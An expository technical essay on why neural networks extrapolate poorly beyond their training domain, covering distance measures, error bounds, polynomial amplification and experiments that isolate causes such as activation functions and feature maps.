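# Why neural networks lose accuracy outside their training domain, and which causes experiments have separated

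## Extrapolation error and what it takes to isolate a cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Scientists and engineers use these networks to predict quantities that are slow or expensive to obtain directly, such as the energy of a molecule or next week's temperature. The predictions are usually good for inputs that resemble the examples, but often bad for inputs beyond the examples' range. Predicting beyond that range is called extrapolation. Researchers have known about the problem since about 1990 and have proposed several causes. Telling these causes apart requires a particular kind of experiment.

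### Fitting a network, and what a good fit leaves open

Suppose someone wants a network to reproduce an unknown relation f, the target function, which turns an input x into a number. The examples are m pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), where each y is the value of f at the matching x, perhaps with some measurement noise. The network computes a function g, whose shape depends on the parameters. A loss scores each prediction. In regression, the prediction of numerical quantities, the usual loss is the squared difference, and training looks for the parameters that minimise its average over the examples:

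(1/m) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The search starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs with different seeds generally produce different networks.

The in-domain error is the average loss on new inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. A low value shows that the network has done more than memorise its examples, but it measures accuracy only in the region those examples came from. If a network is fitted to examples between −3 and 3, adding any multiple of max(0, x − 3) to its output changes nothing in that range. The in-domain error stays the same, while the prediction at x = 6 can take any value. A low in-domain error is therefore no evidence of accuracy outside that region without a further assumption about the target function or about which networks training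 tends to find.

Neural network users were already discussing extrapolation error in July 1993, when someone asked on Usenet whether a network that had learned y = cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that interval. Armstrong (1993) replied that it almost certainly would not, and that the best one could hope for was a constant −1, the value of the cosine at both ends. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a simpler example, a network trained to copy strings of binary digits that all ended in zero. It copied such strings well, but when given 1111 it returned 1110.

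The universal approximation theorem does not guarantee that a network will be accurate outside its training domain. Mathematicians proved several versions of it from the late 1980s on. The best-known version concerns networks with one hidden layer, a row of units between input and output that each apply the same fixed function, called the activation function, to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the activation function is not a polynomial, then for any continuous target function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some sufficiently wide network of this kind stays within the tolerance at every point of the region. The theorem gives no method for finding that network and does not constrain what it does outside the region. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exactness at Inference* that making a network deeper or wider does not help outside the region, because no data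 constrain the fit there.

Their main test case shows how wide the gap can be. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² from examples between −3 and 3. One network used the activation function ReLU, which is max(0, z), so its output consists of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last example. If the slope at the edge is about 6, as it is for x², the network predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network has enough units to do better. Rocha and colleagues give f″h²/16 as the smallest error that straight pieces of equal width h can achieve on a curve with second derivative f″. With 65 pieces spread over the interval from −6 to 6, that error is about 0.004. A network of the same size can therefore follow x² closely all the way to 6, but the examples between −3 and 3 barely distinguish such a network from the one that training found.

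### Training domain, support and covariate shift

The training domain is the region of inputs from which the training examples come, in this case the interval from −3 to 3. The support of a probability distribution is the set of inputs to which the distribution gives weight. If the training inputs are random draws from a distribution, the support of that distribution is the training domain, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Xu and colleagues, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), made this into a measurable quantity. Let P be a distribution over inputs that all lie outside the training support, and let ℓ be the loss. The extrapolation error of a network g is then its expected loss under P:

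E[ℓ(g(x), f(x))], with x drawn from P

This number depends on P as much as on the network. The line that continues x² past x = 3 along its tangent is 6x − 9, and its error is (x − 3)², which is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 9 at x = 6. An extrapolation error therefore means very little unless we know where it was measured.

Researchers draw the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation in different places. In his widely read FAQ on neural networks, Sarle counted a case as interpolation if nearby training cases more or less surrounded it, and as extrapolation otherwise. A stricter rule counts an input as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Balestriero and colleagues applied the strict rule in 2021 and concluded that networks working on high-dimensional data always extrapolate, because new inputs practically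 never fall inside the hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) accepts the geometry but disputes that it rules out interpolation in any useful sense. The hull seems a poor boundary for studying extrapolation error, because in-domain error already covers new inputs from the training distribution, whether or not they fall inside the hull, and networks often do well on them.

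Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and use while the relation from input to output stays the same. It can occur without extrapolation. For example, if a network is trained on inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3 and then used mostly on inputs near 2, the shift occurs inside its training domain. One remedy is to give the training examples near 2 more weight in the loss. This remedy is unavailable when the new inputs lie outside the training domain, because there are no examples there to reweight.

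Extrapolation error differs from error caused by a change in the relation between input and output. Consider a network that predicts the force in a spring from its extension, trained only on small extensions. Using it at large extensions is a covariate shift, and a wrong answer there is an extrapolation error. If the spring has rusted since training, the same extension produces a different force, so the network is wrong even on its training inputs, and no architecture or loss could have prevented this. The distinction is harder to apply when the inputs omit a relevant variable. If the force also depends on temperature, moving the spring to a colder room is a covariate shift when temperature is among the inputs, but it changes the relation from extension to force when temperature is left out.

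Much of the theory of covariate shift bounds the error on new inputs by the in-domain error plus a penalty for the distance between the old and new input distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, explain why such bounds are weak. If the training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the new inputs fill a cube with sides longer by δ, the usual distance between the two distributions is of order δ√d. More training data can drive the in-domain error to zero, but it does not reduce the penalty.

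This limits what can be guaranteed, but actual networks can do better. In two of Adcock and colleagues' experiments, one on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and one on fluid flow, the error on shifted inputs kept falling as the number of examples grew, although more slowly than the in-domain error. They also prove that this can happen when the new inputs lie entirely outside the training support, if the target function is smooth enough. Roughly, each input variable has a number that is larger the less smooth the function is in that variable, and the sum of these numbers must stay below a limit that tightens as the test region grows. By their formula, for the error to shrink about in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples (ignoring logarithmic factors), a test cube with sides twice as long as the training cube's requires a sum about 18 times smaller than a test cube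 with sides a tenth longer. The theorem applies to families of networks constructed to imitate polynomials and to an exact minimum of the loss, and ordinary training need not produce either. Still, it shows that the guarantee lacked an assumption about the target function, and that this assumption quickly becomes stricter as the test region grows.

### The first studies

*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) traces the experimental literature back to Kramer and Leonard in 1990, who found that multilayer perceptrons, the standard fully connected networks, behaved anomalously in a fault-diagnosis application. Two papers from 1992, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, are now the usual citations. Xu and colleagues cite both for the finding that multilayer perceptrons do not extrapolate well on simple polynomials.

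Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, set out to explain Kramer and Leonard's result on classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. They argued that the poor behaviour came from a mismatch between application and technique, not from a deficiency in the network, because some applications require extrapolation as well as interpolation. In their own simulations, networks performed satisfactorily in suitable applications. This account helps identify where to expect trouble, but it does not explain why a network that has to extrapolate goes wrong in one way rather than another.

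Ten years later, Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, addressed that question more directly. Browne trained multilayer perceptrons on the identity function, the same copying task that Marcus describes, and found that the representation of the inputs had a marked effect on extrapolation. The function to be learned was the same throughout, so this is an early example of an experiment aimed at one factor.

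### Five candidate causes

The explanations that researchers have proposed since then fall roughly into five groups.

- The training data leave the answer open, because many functions agree on the training domain and differ outside it.
- The activation function and the architecture determine how a network continues a function where the data stop.
- The training points are too few, span too narrow a range or sit in the wrong places.
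- The loss weighs some errors more heavily than others, and training computes it only at certain inputs.
- Predictions outside the training domain are so sensitive to the parameters that small differences between equally good fits turn into large errors.

These five explanations can overlap. The first always applies to some degree, because no set of examples alone determines what a function does elsewhere. One can read the other four as accounts of which function a particular training run produces, out of all those that fit the examples.

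### What counts as isolating a cause

To isolate a cause, an experimenter varies one factor, holds the rest as equal as possible and observes whether the extrapolation error changes. The x² experiment by Rocha and colleagues is a reasonable model. They trained three networks of 64 hidden units on x² with the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and changed only the activation function. All three networks fitted x² almost exactly between −3 and 3 but went wrong in different ways outside that interval.

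If one network fits worse than another within the training domain, its larger error outside may result from the same poor fit, and the factor under study may have no specific effect on extrapolation. Experiments therefore have to match the networks' in-domain error, or at least report it next to the extrapolation error.

A single training run can also suggest the wrong rule, because the seed alone can change the outcome. For one of the three activation functions, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment at widths from 4 to 128 units with three seeds. In 14 of the 15 networks, the output grew without limit in both directions. In the other, it levelled off on one side. That network also had the worst fit of those at its width, so its result doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of in-domain error.

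Holding a factor fixed can be difficult. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues tested how more data affects error inside the training domain. They kept a ReLU network at twelve hidden units, which allows at most twelve corners between its straight pieces, and raised the number of examples of x² from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, nearly eightfold, and they attribute most of the gain to better placement of the corners. But the number of corners the network used also rose, from 10 to 12, which could have reduced the error too. By their formula, two more corners would lower the best achievable error only by a factor of about 1.4, so their attribution holds up.

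A positive control is a version of the experiment without the suspected cause, in which accuracy should return. Without one, experimenters can't rule out other explanations for a failure to extrapolate, such as too little training. Rocha and colleagues use the target |x|, which consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly, and after training on an interval that contains the corner, it extrapolates with essentially no error. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports a similar contrast: ReLU networks had much smaller extrapolation errors on straight lines than on polynomials of degree two and three. Such controls make a general defect in training an unlikely explanation. However, |x| is also easier than x² for a ReLU network to fit inside the training domain, so changing the target changes the in-domain error too.

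Controls can also succeed for the wrong reason. The sigmoid activation function flattens out on both sides, so the output of a network that uses it eventually becomes constant far from the training data. If the target function also flattens out, the error there stays small even though the network has learned nothing about that region.

The controls run by Rocha and colleagues fall well short of showing, as they claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation equivalent in structure to whatever generated the data. Adcock and colleagues prove that networks that only approximate a smooth target can still become steadily more accurate in a bounded region outside the training support. The x² and |x| results are consistent with a narrower claim, that the activation function determines how the network extrapolates far from the data and that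 exact agreement with the target matters most when the distance from the data is unbounded.

Many published results on extrapolation show a correlation without isolating a cause. Suppose a researcher trains a hundred networks and finds that those with high curvature, meaning that the loss rises steeply when the parameters change a little, also have high extrapolation error. Curvature might cause the error, or the step size used in training might affect both. If step size is responsible, lowering the curvature by some other means would not reduce the error. The correlation is a reason to run an experiment that changes only the curvature.

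Comparisons between whole methods have a different weakness, because the methods can differ in several ways at once. A new architecture often has more parameters, another activation function and its own feature map (a fixed transformation applied to the inputs before the network). If it extrapolates better than the old one, that may be reason enough for an engineer to adopt it, but it doesn't show which change caused the improvement, or whether any of them would have done so alone. Testing this requires removing the components one at a time and retraining with several seeds each time.

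## How error grows with distance from the training data

Extrapolation error usually rises as test inputs move away from the training domain. The rate of increase depends partly on the distance measure used, and an input can lie outside the training domain by one common measure but inside it by another.

### Ways to measure the distance

The simplest measure of distance from the training data is the distance to the edge of a box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each input variable. An input lies outside the box if at least one of its values is out of range. This distance is easy to compute, but it ignores how the variables vary together. If the training examples are the heights and weights of adults, the box contains a person 1.95 metres tall who weighs 45 kilograms, because both values occur among the examples, though hardly ever in the same person.

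The convex hull would probably exclude this person, but it also includes any holes in the data. If the inputs are wind directions coded as points on a circle, the centre of the circle lies inside the hull even though it is one radius away from every example. The distance to the nearest training point handles both cases, but it depends on the units. Switching height from metres to centimetres makes differences in height count a hundred times more, so researchers usually rescale the variables first.

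In high dimensions the hull becomes nearly useless as a boundary. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. Their simulations showed that the number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. The requirement therefore applies even to data lying along a single curve, if the curve bends through all d dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that with fewer points than dimensions the hull is flat, like a triangle in ordinary space, so a new point almost never lands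 on it.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of pixels they kept. They also tested random subsets of the 512 internal features of ResNet18, an image network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. With ten features, 90 to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull. With thirty, 14% of the handwritten digits did, and at most 1% of the images in two collections of photographs. By contrast, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* reports that most test points lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Both papers still conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, and the later one found that measures of closeness to the training data track accuracy better.

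In high dimensions, the distance to the nearest training example hardly separates new inputs inside the training domain from inputs outside it. If 1,000 training points are spread throughout a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions, a new point from the same cube is typically more than 3 units from the nearest of them. Stretching the cube by a tenth moves a typical point by only about 0.6 units.

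Density measures how crowded the training data are around an input. A common estimate, the kernel density estimate, places a small bump at every training point and adds up the bumps. Density can also be low in a gap in the middle of the data, so low density does not always mean extrapolation.

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of inputs. If the training distribution were a pile of sand to be reshaped into the test distribution, W₁ would be the smallest possible average distance that the grains travel. W₂ would be the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance.

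### A bound from the slopes

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_f be the constant of the target function f and L_g that of the network g. Let x be a test input and x* the training point nearest to it, at distance D. The error at x then satisfies

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x*)| + |g(x*) − f(x*)| + |f(x*) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x*) − f(x*)| + (L_f + L_g) D

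The error at x is at most the error at the nearest training point plus the distance to that point times the sum of the target's and the network's Lipschitz constants. The error reaches this bound only if the target and the network change in opposite directions between the two points, each at its maximum rate.

Errors usually don't reach this bound. In the x² example, the training data lie between −3 and 3, and the prediction continues past 3 along the tangent 6x − 9. Between 3 and 6, the target's slope is at most 12 and the prediction's is 6, so the bound at x = 6 is (12 + 6) × 3 = 54, while the actual error is 9. At x = 3.1, the bound is 1.22 and the actual error is 0.01. The bound is loosest, relative to the actual error, near the edge of the training data because it doesn't account for a well-fitted network having roughly the right slope there.

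### Continuing along the tangent

Suppose a network has the right value and slope at the edge of the training data and continues in a straight line. By Taylor's theorem, its error at distance d is ½|f″|d², where f″ is the second derivative of the target at some point between the edge and the test input. For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the error is d², as seen earlier. It is 1 at x = 4 and 4 at x = 5, which is twice as far from the edge.

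How fast the error grows depends on how it is measured. As a share of the true value, the error is 6% at x = 4 and 25% at x = 6, and it approaches 100% at large x, where 6x − 9 is negligible next to x². The squared error is 1 at x = 4 and 81 at x = 6, and it grows with the fourth power of the distance.

A trained network is also slightly wrong at the edge of the training range. If its value there is off by a and its slope by b, the error on x² at distance d past the edge is at most a + b·d + d². With a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the slope term is the largest between d = 0.05 and d = 0.2, and the d² term, which comes from the target's curvature, is the largest beyond that. The same network's error can therefore look almost constant, roughly linear or quadratic in d, depending on the range of distances tested.

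### Polynomial amplification

Polynomials can do much worse. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree at most n, and a fitted polynomial of degree n stays within e of it on the interval from −1 to 1. The difference between the two is also a polynomial of degree at most n. Of all such polynomials that stay within e on the interval, the one that grows fastest outside is e·T_n, where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. Inside the interval T_n(cos θ) = cos nθ, so it only oscillates between −1 and 1. At a point w > 1 it takes the value

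T_n(w) = (zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ)/2, with z = w + √(w² − 1)

Since z is greater than 1, the second term soon becomes negligible, and the error can reach about e·zⁿ/2. The table gives the factor by which an error inside the interval can grow.

| Degree n | w = 1.1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 62 | 362 |
| 10 | 42 | 7,560 | 262,000 |
| 20 | 3,560 | 114 million | 137 billion |

A degree-10 polynomial that is accurate to 0.001 inside the interval could be off by 0.04 at w = 1.1 and by 7.6 at w = 1.5.

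Raising the degree improves the fit inside the interval but amplifies whatever error remains. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out the best compromise for analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series around each point. Each such function has a smoothness number ρ > 1, and the error of a good polynomial fit inside the interval shrinks like ρ⁻ⁿ. Outside, this error becomes about (z/ρ)ⁿ, while errors of size ε in the data become about ε·zⁿ. The two are equal when ρ⁻ⁿ = ε. With the degree chosen in this way, the error at w is roughly

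ε^α, with α = 1 − log z / log ρ

At the edge of the training data, α is 1, so the extrapolation is as accurate as the data. α falls to 0 at w = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the error can no longer be controlled.

For the function 1/(1 + x²), that point is about 1.41. With data accurate to 16 digits, and leaving constant factors aside, the formula gives about 8 correct digits at 1.1 and 2 at 1.3. If the data are accurate to one part in a thousand, the error at 1.1 is about 0.03. Demanet and Townsend also proved that no other method using equally spaced samples, including a neural network, can do asymptotically better in the worst case once the samples are dense enough that data errors limit the accuracy. A method can do better on a particular function only by using more information about it or by chance.

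The amplification factors in the table matter for networks built to imitate polynomials, such as those in the proofs by Adcock and colleagues, but they do not carry over directly to ordinary networks. Along any straight path away from the training data, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, so it cannot keep growing like a polynomial of degree 10.

### Bounds that add a Wasserstein distance

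The Lipschitz bound concerns a single input, but one can average it over a distribution. Pair each test input with a training input according to the cheapest plan for moving one distribution onto the other. Within a pair, the error changes by at most (L_f + L_g) times the distance between the two inputs. Averaging over all pairs gives

average test error ≤ average in-domain error + (L_f + L_g) W₁

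A similar bound holds for squared errors, with W₂ in place of W₁ and a constant that also grows with the typical size of the inputs.

Such bounds stop being informative in high dimensions, as the stretched cube from Adcock and colleagues shows. The optimal transport plan from the cube [0,1]^d to [0,1+δ]^d multiplies every coordinate by 1 + δ, so a coordinate u moves by δu. Since u² averages 1/3 over the interval [0,1], the average squared distance is δ²d/3. This gives W₂ = δ√(d/3), which matches the δ√d in their example up to a constant factor. For δ = 0.1, W₂ is about 0.06 in one dimension and 0.58 in a hundred.

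If the target's values lie between 0 and 1 and the two Lipschitz constants add up to 2, the penalty in a hundred dimensions is about 1.2. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so the bound guarantees less than a constant guess does. The actual errors may be much smaller. In the aircraft-wing and fluid-flow experiments of Adcock and colleagues, the squared errors were far below the Wasserstein distances.

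They therefore use a bound that multiplies the in-domain error by a factor Δ. To define Δ, they compare pairs of functions that the chosen type of model can produce. Δ is the largest ratio of a pair's maximum difference on the test region to its root-mean-square difference on the training domain. The test error is at most Δ times the in-domain error, plus terms for how well this type of model can fit the target at all. Unlike an added penalty, the first part goes to zero with the in-domain error. For polynomials of degree n in one variable, Δ is at most n·zⁿ, which is essentially the amplification factor again. Extrapolation then succeeds if the in-domain error shrinks faster than Δ grows, which for an analytic target means z < ρ.

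Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaSP*, use Wasserstein distance to break a large shift into small ones. They train neural operators, which map a whole input function to an output function, without running a numerical solver. They start by inventing solutions of a differential equation and computing the inputs that would have produced them. For Gaussian random functions, they prove that these inputs and the ones of interest generally have mutually singular distributions, meaning that some set has probability one under one distribution and zero under the other. Without further assumptions about the network, a perfect fit to the invented data therefore guarantees nothing about its accuracy on the inputs of interest.

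One method moves the training distribution gradually towards the target distribution. At each stage, the current network predicts solutions for slightly shifted inputs, and the method uses the equation to compute the inputs that exactly match those predictions, which gives new training pairs. On three equations, this reduced the error by factors of 3.9, 9.5 and 4.6 compared with the best competing method that also used no solver. According to the accompanying analysis, dividing the path into more steps makes the error bound worse unless the network generalises well to nearby distributions. Because each stage retrains the network on new data, the improvement isn't evidence about distance alone.

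### Measured errors of neural operators

In *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) systematically measured how error varies with distance from the training data. They used DeepONets, which are neural operators with two parts. One part receives the input function's values at fixed sensor points, and the other receives the location at which to predict the output. The prediction is a sum of products of the two parts' outputs.

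The networks had to learn two tasks. In the first, the input is a function v on the interval from 0 to 1, and the output is its antiderivative. In the second, v is a source term in a diffusion-reaction equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts, and the output is the solution over space and time. The input functions were random samples from Gaussian processes. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (Boullé and Townsend, 2023) describes these processes as a common source of training inputs for neural operators.

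A larger correlation length l gives smoother functions, because the values at x₁ and x₂ have correlation exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²/2l²). Zhu and colleagues trained on 1,000 functions with one value of l and tested on functions with another, using values from 0.1 to 1.0. They call it extrapolation when the two values differ. A process of this kind does not strictly rule out any continuous function, so the training domain here is the set of functions that the process has a realistic chance of producing at the training value of l.

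When the training and test functions had the same correlation length l, the relative error was below 1%. When the test functions were rougher than the training functions, the error grew with the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the processes that generated them. Averaged over ten runs, the error was proportional to W₂^1.7 for the antiderivative. For the diffusion-reaction equation, it was proportional to W₂^2.1 with a weak reaction term and W₂^1.9 with a strong one. Doubling the distance thus multiplied the error by 3.2 to 4.3. In one later test on the antiderivative, the error rose from 0.93% to 11.6% when the network was trained at l = 0.5 and tested at l = 0.2.

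The exponents are close to the tangent law's exponent of 2, but this may be a coincidence. They come from fitting the measurements, and W₂ measures the distance between two random processes, not the distance of one input from an edge. The exponents also depend on the target, as error grew more slowly for the stronger, more nonlinear reaction than for the weak one, and the difference was statistically clear. Zhu and colleagues found this surprising and describe it as preliminary.

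The error stayed small when the test functions were smoother than the training functions. Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so training at l = 0.5 and testing at l = 0.2 involves the same distance as training at 0.2 and testing at 0.5, but only the first leads to a large error. Distance alone therefore cannot determine the error, even for a fixed task.

A likely explanation is that the distance adds up the absolute differences between training and test strength at each frequency, while a network has more trouble with large ratios. According to the correlation formula, no frequency becomes more than about 1.6 times stronger in amplitude when l changes from 0.2 in training to 0.5 in testing. In the opposite direction, waves with two full cycles per unit of length become about 2,500 times stronger, so the test functions contain patterns that were almost absent from the training functions. The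 theory of Adcock and colleagues similarly limits the ratio between test and training amplitudes at each frequency, but it covers bounded random inputs, not Gaussian ones, so it supports this explanation only by analogy.

Zhu and colleagues also varied other factors while keeping the test distribution fixed, on the diffusion-reaction equation with training at l = 0.5.

- With 100 training functions and widths from 1 to 500 units, the error first fell and then rose again. The best width was smaller for rough test functions than for functions like the training ones.
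- Longer training had the same effect. The error on rougher functions started rising earlier than the in-domain error did.
- More training functions, from 10 up to 2,000, reduced the error on rougher functions, but with diminishing returns.
- In a comparison of five activation functions at l = 0.3, ReLU and a triangular "hat" function did best.

All of these changes altered the error without altering the distance between the training and test processes. Using the known equation had a larger effect. For the antiderivative, Zhu and colleagues adjusted part of the trained network separately for each new input so that its output satisfied the equation, which cut the error from 11.6% to 1.5%. A network trained from scratch on the equation for each input reached 1.8%, so most of the accuracy seems to have come from the equation. They also propose measuring how badly a prediction violates the equation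 to flag predictions that may be inaccurate. In their test, the violation stayed near its usual level for smoother inputs and rose sharply for rougher ones, so it distinguished two cases that have the same Wasserstein distance.

### Residuals against density and distance

Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, studied another kind of model, symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They used genetic programming, in which candidate formulas compete and recombine over many generations. For one formula from a single run on the Gurson dataset, they plotted the absolute error of each prediction separately against two measures of distance, the density of the training data around the input and the input's distance from the centre of the training data.

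The errors rose as the data became sparser and as the distance increased, mainly among the extrapolation points. The paper calls the trend with density slight and concludes that both sparsity and distance make extrapolation harder. However, the plots can't separate the two effects, because the extrapolation points were both far from the centre and in sparse regions. One formula from one run is also a weak basis for generalising, especially to neural networks.

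The same study's main experiment comes closer to an intervention. Ramlan and colleagues took the tenth of the training points with the lowest density, added random noise to their inputs to create new points nearby, and used a "teacher" model to supply the new points' answers. They trained a "student" model with and without these points. On six datasets, they tried neural networks, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and two versions of genetic programming as teachers and as students.

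Filling in sparse regions reduced the extrapolation error in 52 of 96 combinations, and 43 of those improvements were statistically significant. On test points inside the training range, the error fell in 48 of 96. This is close to no overall effect in either region, although genetic programming benefited more often as a student than the other models did. If sparsity were the main cause of the error, the added points should have helped in most cases. However, a model supplied their labels, so adding points also added wrong answers. The experiment therefore changed density and label quality together, and its mixed results don't rule out an effect of density.

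### Why distance predicts error without causing it

Other factors that affect the error, such as the density of the training data, usually change with distance. In many datasets the examples thin out towards the edge, so only a few points determine the network's value and slope there. Predictions far outside the data depend on that poorly determined value and slope, so it would be hard to say how much of their error comes from distance and how much from the scarcity of data near the edge.

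The size of the target often changes too. If predictions of x² are always 10% too low, the absolute error quadruples from 0.9 at x = 3 to 3.6 at x = 6, although the relative error stays the same.

At a fixed distance from the training data, the error also depends on the target's curvature. Suppose the training interval ends at x = 3 and the prediction follows the target's tangent from there. If the target is x², the error is d², where d = x − 3, which is 1 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6. If the target is x³, the error is 9d² + d³, which is 10 at x = 4 and 108 at x = 6. If the target is a straight line, the error is zero. The training interval, test points and kind of continuation are the same in all three cases, so the differences in error come entirely from the target.

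The error can fall as the distance from the training data grows. Beyond the edge of the data at x = π, Armstrong's constant prediction of −1 for the cosine has an error of 1 + cos x, which rises from 0 at the edge to 2 at x = 2π, then returns to 0 at x = 3π. Moving away from the data along an input variable that doesn't affect the target adds no error if the function the network has learned doesn't depend on that variable either.

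Distance is hard to test as a cause because moving the test input away from the data also changes the target's value there, and often its curvature. An error curve from a single trained network therefore cannot isolate the effect of distance. An experimenter can instead fix the test input and move the edge of the training domain towards it, which keeps the target's value at that input the same. But this requires either adding examples, which changes the sample size, or spreading the same number over a wider range, which lowers the sampling density.

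## Many functions fit the training data and differ outside it

An experimenter can change what a model assumes about the target function while keeping the training data and the test inputs fixed, but can't change the distance between them without changing one or the other. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that change the assumptions in this way. It also proves a limit on how well two candidate functions can be distinguished using a set of examples.

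### What the training data can rule out

Consider two candidates for the target function, P₁ and P₂, and let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs. One such pair is the sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π, ε is 0.0016 and the polynomial never differs from the sine by more than about 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

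Suppose that one candidate is the true target function, and that the n training examples contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes the examples and names one of the candidates. A test that always names P₁ is right every time if P₁ is the target but never if P₂ is, so the useful measure is how often a test is right about the candidate it identifies less reliably. Aguilar and colleagues prove that this probability is at most

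Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof uses a classical argument that treats the values of P₁ at the n training inputs as one point in n-dimensional space and the values of P₂ as another. The training data are one of these points plus noise, and the best test picks whichever point is nearer to the data. The two points are about √n·ε apart, and the noise along the line between them has standard deviation σ. The test errs when the noise toward the wrong point exceeds half the distance, which gives the formula. Averaging over random inputs can't raise the limit, because the success probability is a concave function of the squared distance.

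With 200 examples, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, √n·ε is about 1.004 and 2σ is 1, so the limit is Φ(1.004) = 84.2%. Any test is therefore wrong at least 16% of the time for at least one of the two candidates. With 800 examples, the limit would rise to 97.8%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the training data and scores it on the rest, has the same limit because it uses only these examples.

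Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the noise is small. For the sine and its polynomial with 128 examples, the bound is 54% at σ = 0.1, 82% at σ = 0.01 and practically 100% at σ = 0.001. Several of their experiments, including the one on the sine, have little or no noise in this sense, so the proposition doesn't explain the failures in those experiments.

A network has to choose among far more than two known formulas, though. Some functions equal the sine exactly between −π and π but differ from it outside that interval. For the sine and any one of these functions, ε is 0, so the limit is 50% however many examples there are. Assuming that the target is analytic would exclude these functions, because an analytic function has only one analytic continuation. Demanet and Townsend build their error bounds on this fact. But the assumption would not exclude the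 Taylor polynomial, which is also analytic.

This separates the result from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions. Those theorems no longer apply if the target is assumed to be smooth. That assumption doesn't help choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are smooth, but a few accurate examples beyond π would.

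### The same network with two sets of features

In their main experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free values of sin x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. One version received x as input, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), which is the same for x and x + 2π. Error here is the average absolute error as a percentage of the target's average absolute value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. Averaged over three seeds, both versions had an in-domain error of about 0.3%. The extrapolation error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with (sin x, cos x).

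Both versions used the same training data, hidden layers and optimiser, and their in-domain errors matched. By the standard used here, this isolates the feature map as a cause of the difference outside the training domain. The difference arises because every test input between π and 3π has the same features as some input between −π and π, so the second network never had to extrapolate in the features it received.

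The features helped only because the target was periodic. The network with periodic features had an error of 99.8% when scored against the Taylor polynomial instead of the sine. The network that received x matched neither continuation, with errors of 155.9% against the sine and 100.6% against the polynomial. Those errors were nearly unchanged, at 154.3% and 100.5%, when its training data came from the polynomial.

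A better fit inside the training domain did not ensure accuracy outside it. SINDy, which builds a short formula from a given list of terms, fitted the sine with powers of x up to the ninth. Its in-domain error rounded to 0.0%, but its extrapolation error exceeded 9,999%.

### Right features with the wrong model

The same study includes targets that become a straight line or a flat plane after a change of coordinates. In one experiment, the candidates were x² and the exponential 4^(x−1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The training data were 150 noisy values between 1 and 2, and the test range ran from 2 to 10. Plotting log y against log x makes x² a straight line, while plotting log y against x does the same for the exponential.

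In straight-line fits by least squares, the choice of coordinates largely determined the extrapolation, whichever function had produced the data. Extrapolation errors were 3.2% for x² fitted in log-log coordinates and 12.8% for the exponential fitted as log y against x. Swapping the coordinates raised the errors to over 9,999% for x² and 99.8% for the exponential, because each fit then approximated the other function. On the test range, the log-log line fitted to exponential data came within 5.6% of x², and the line for log y against x fitted to x² data came within 13.5% of the exponential.

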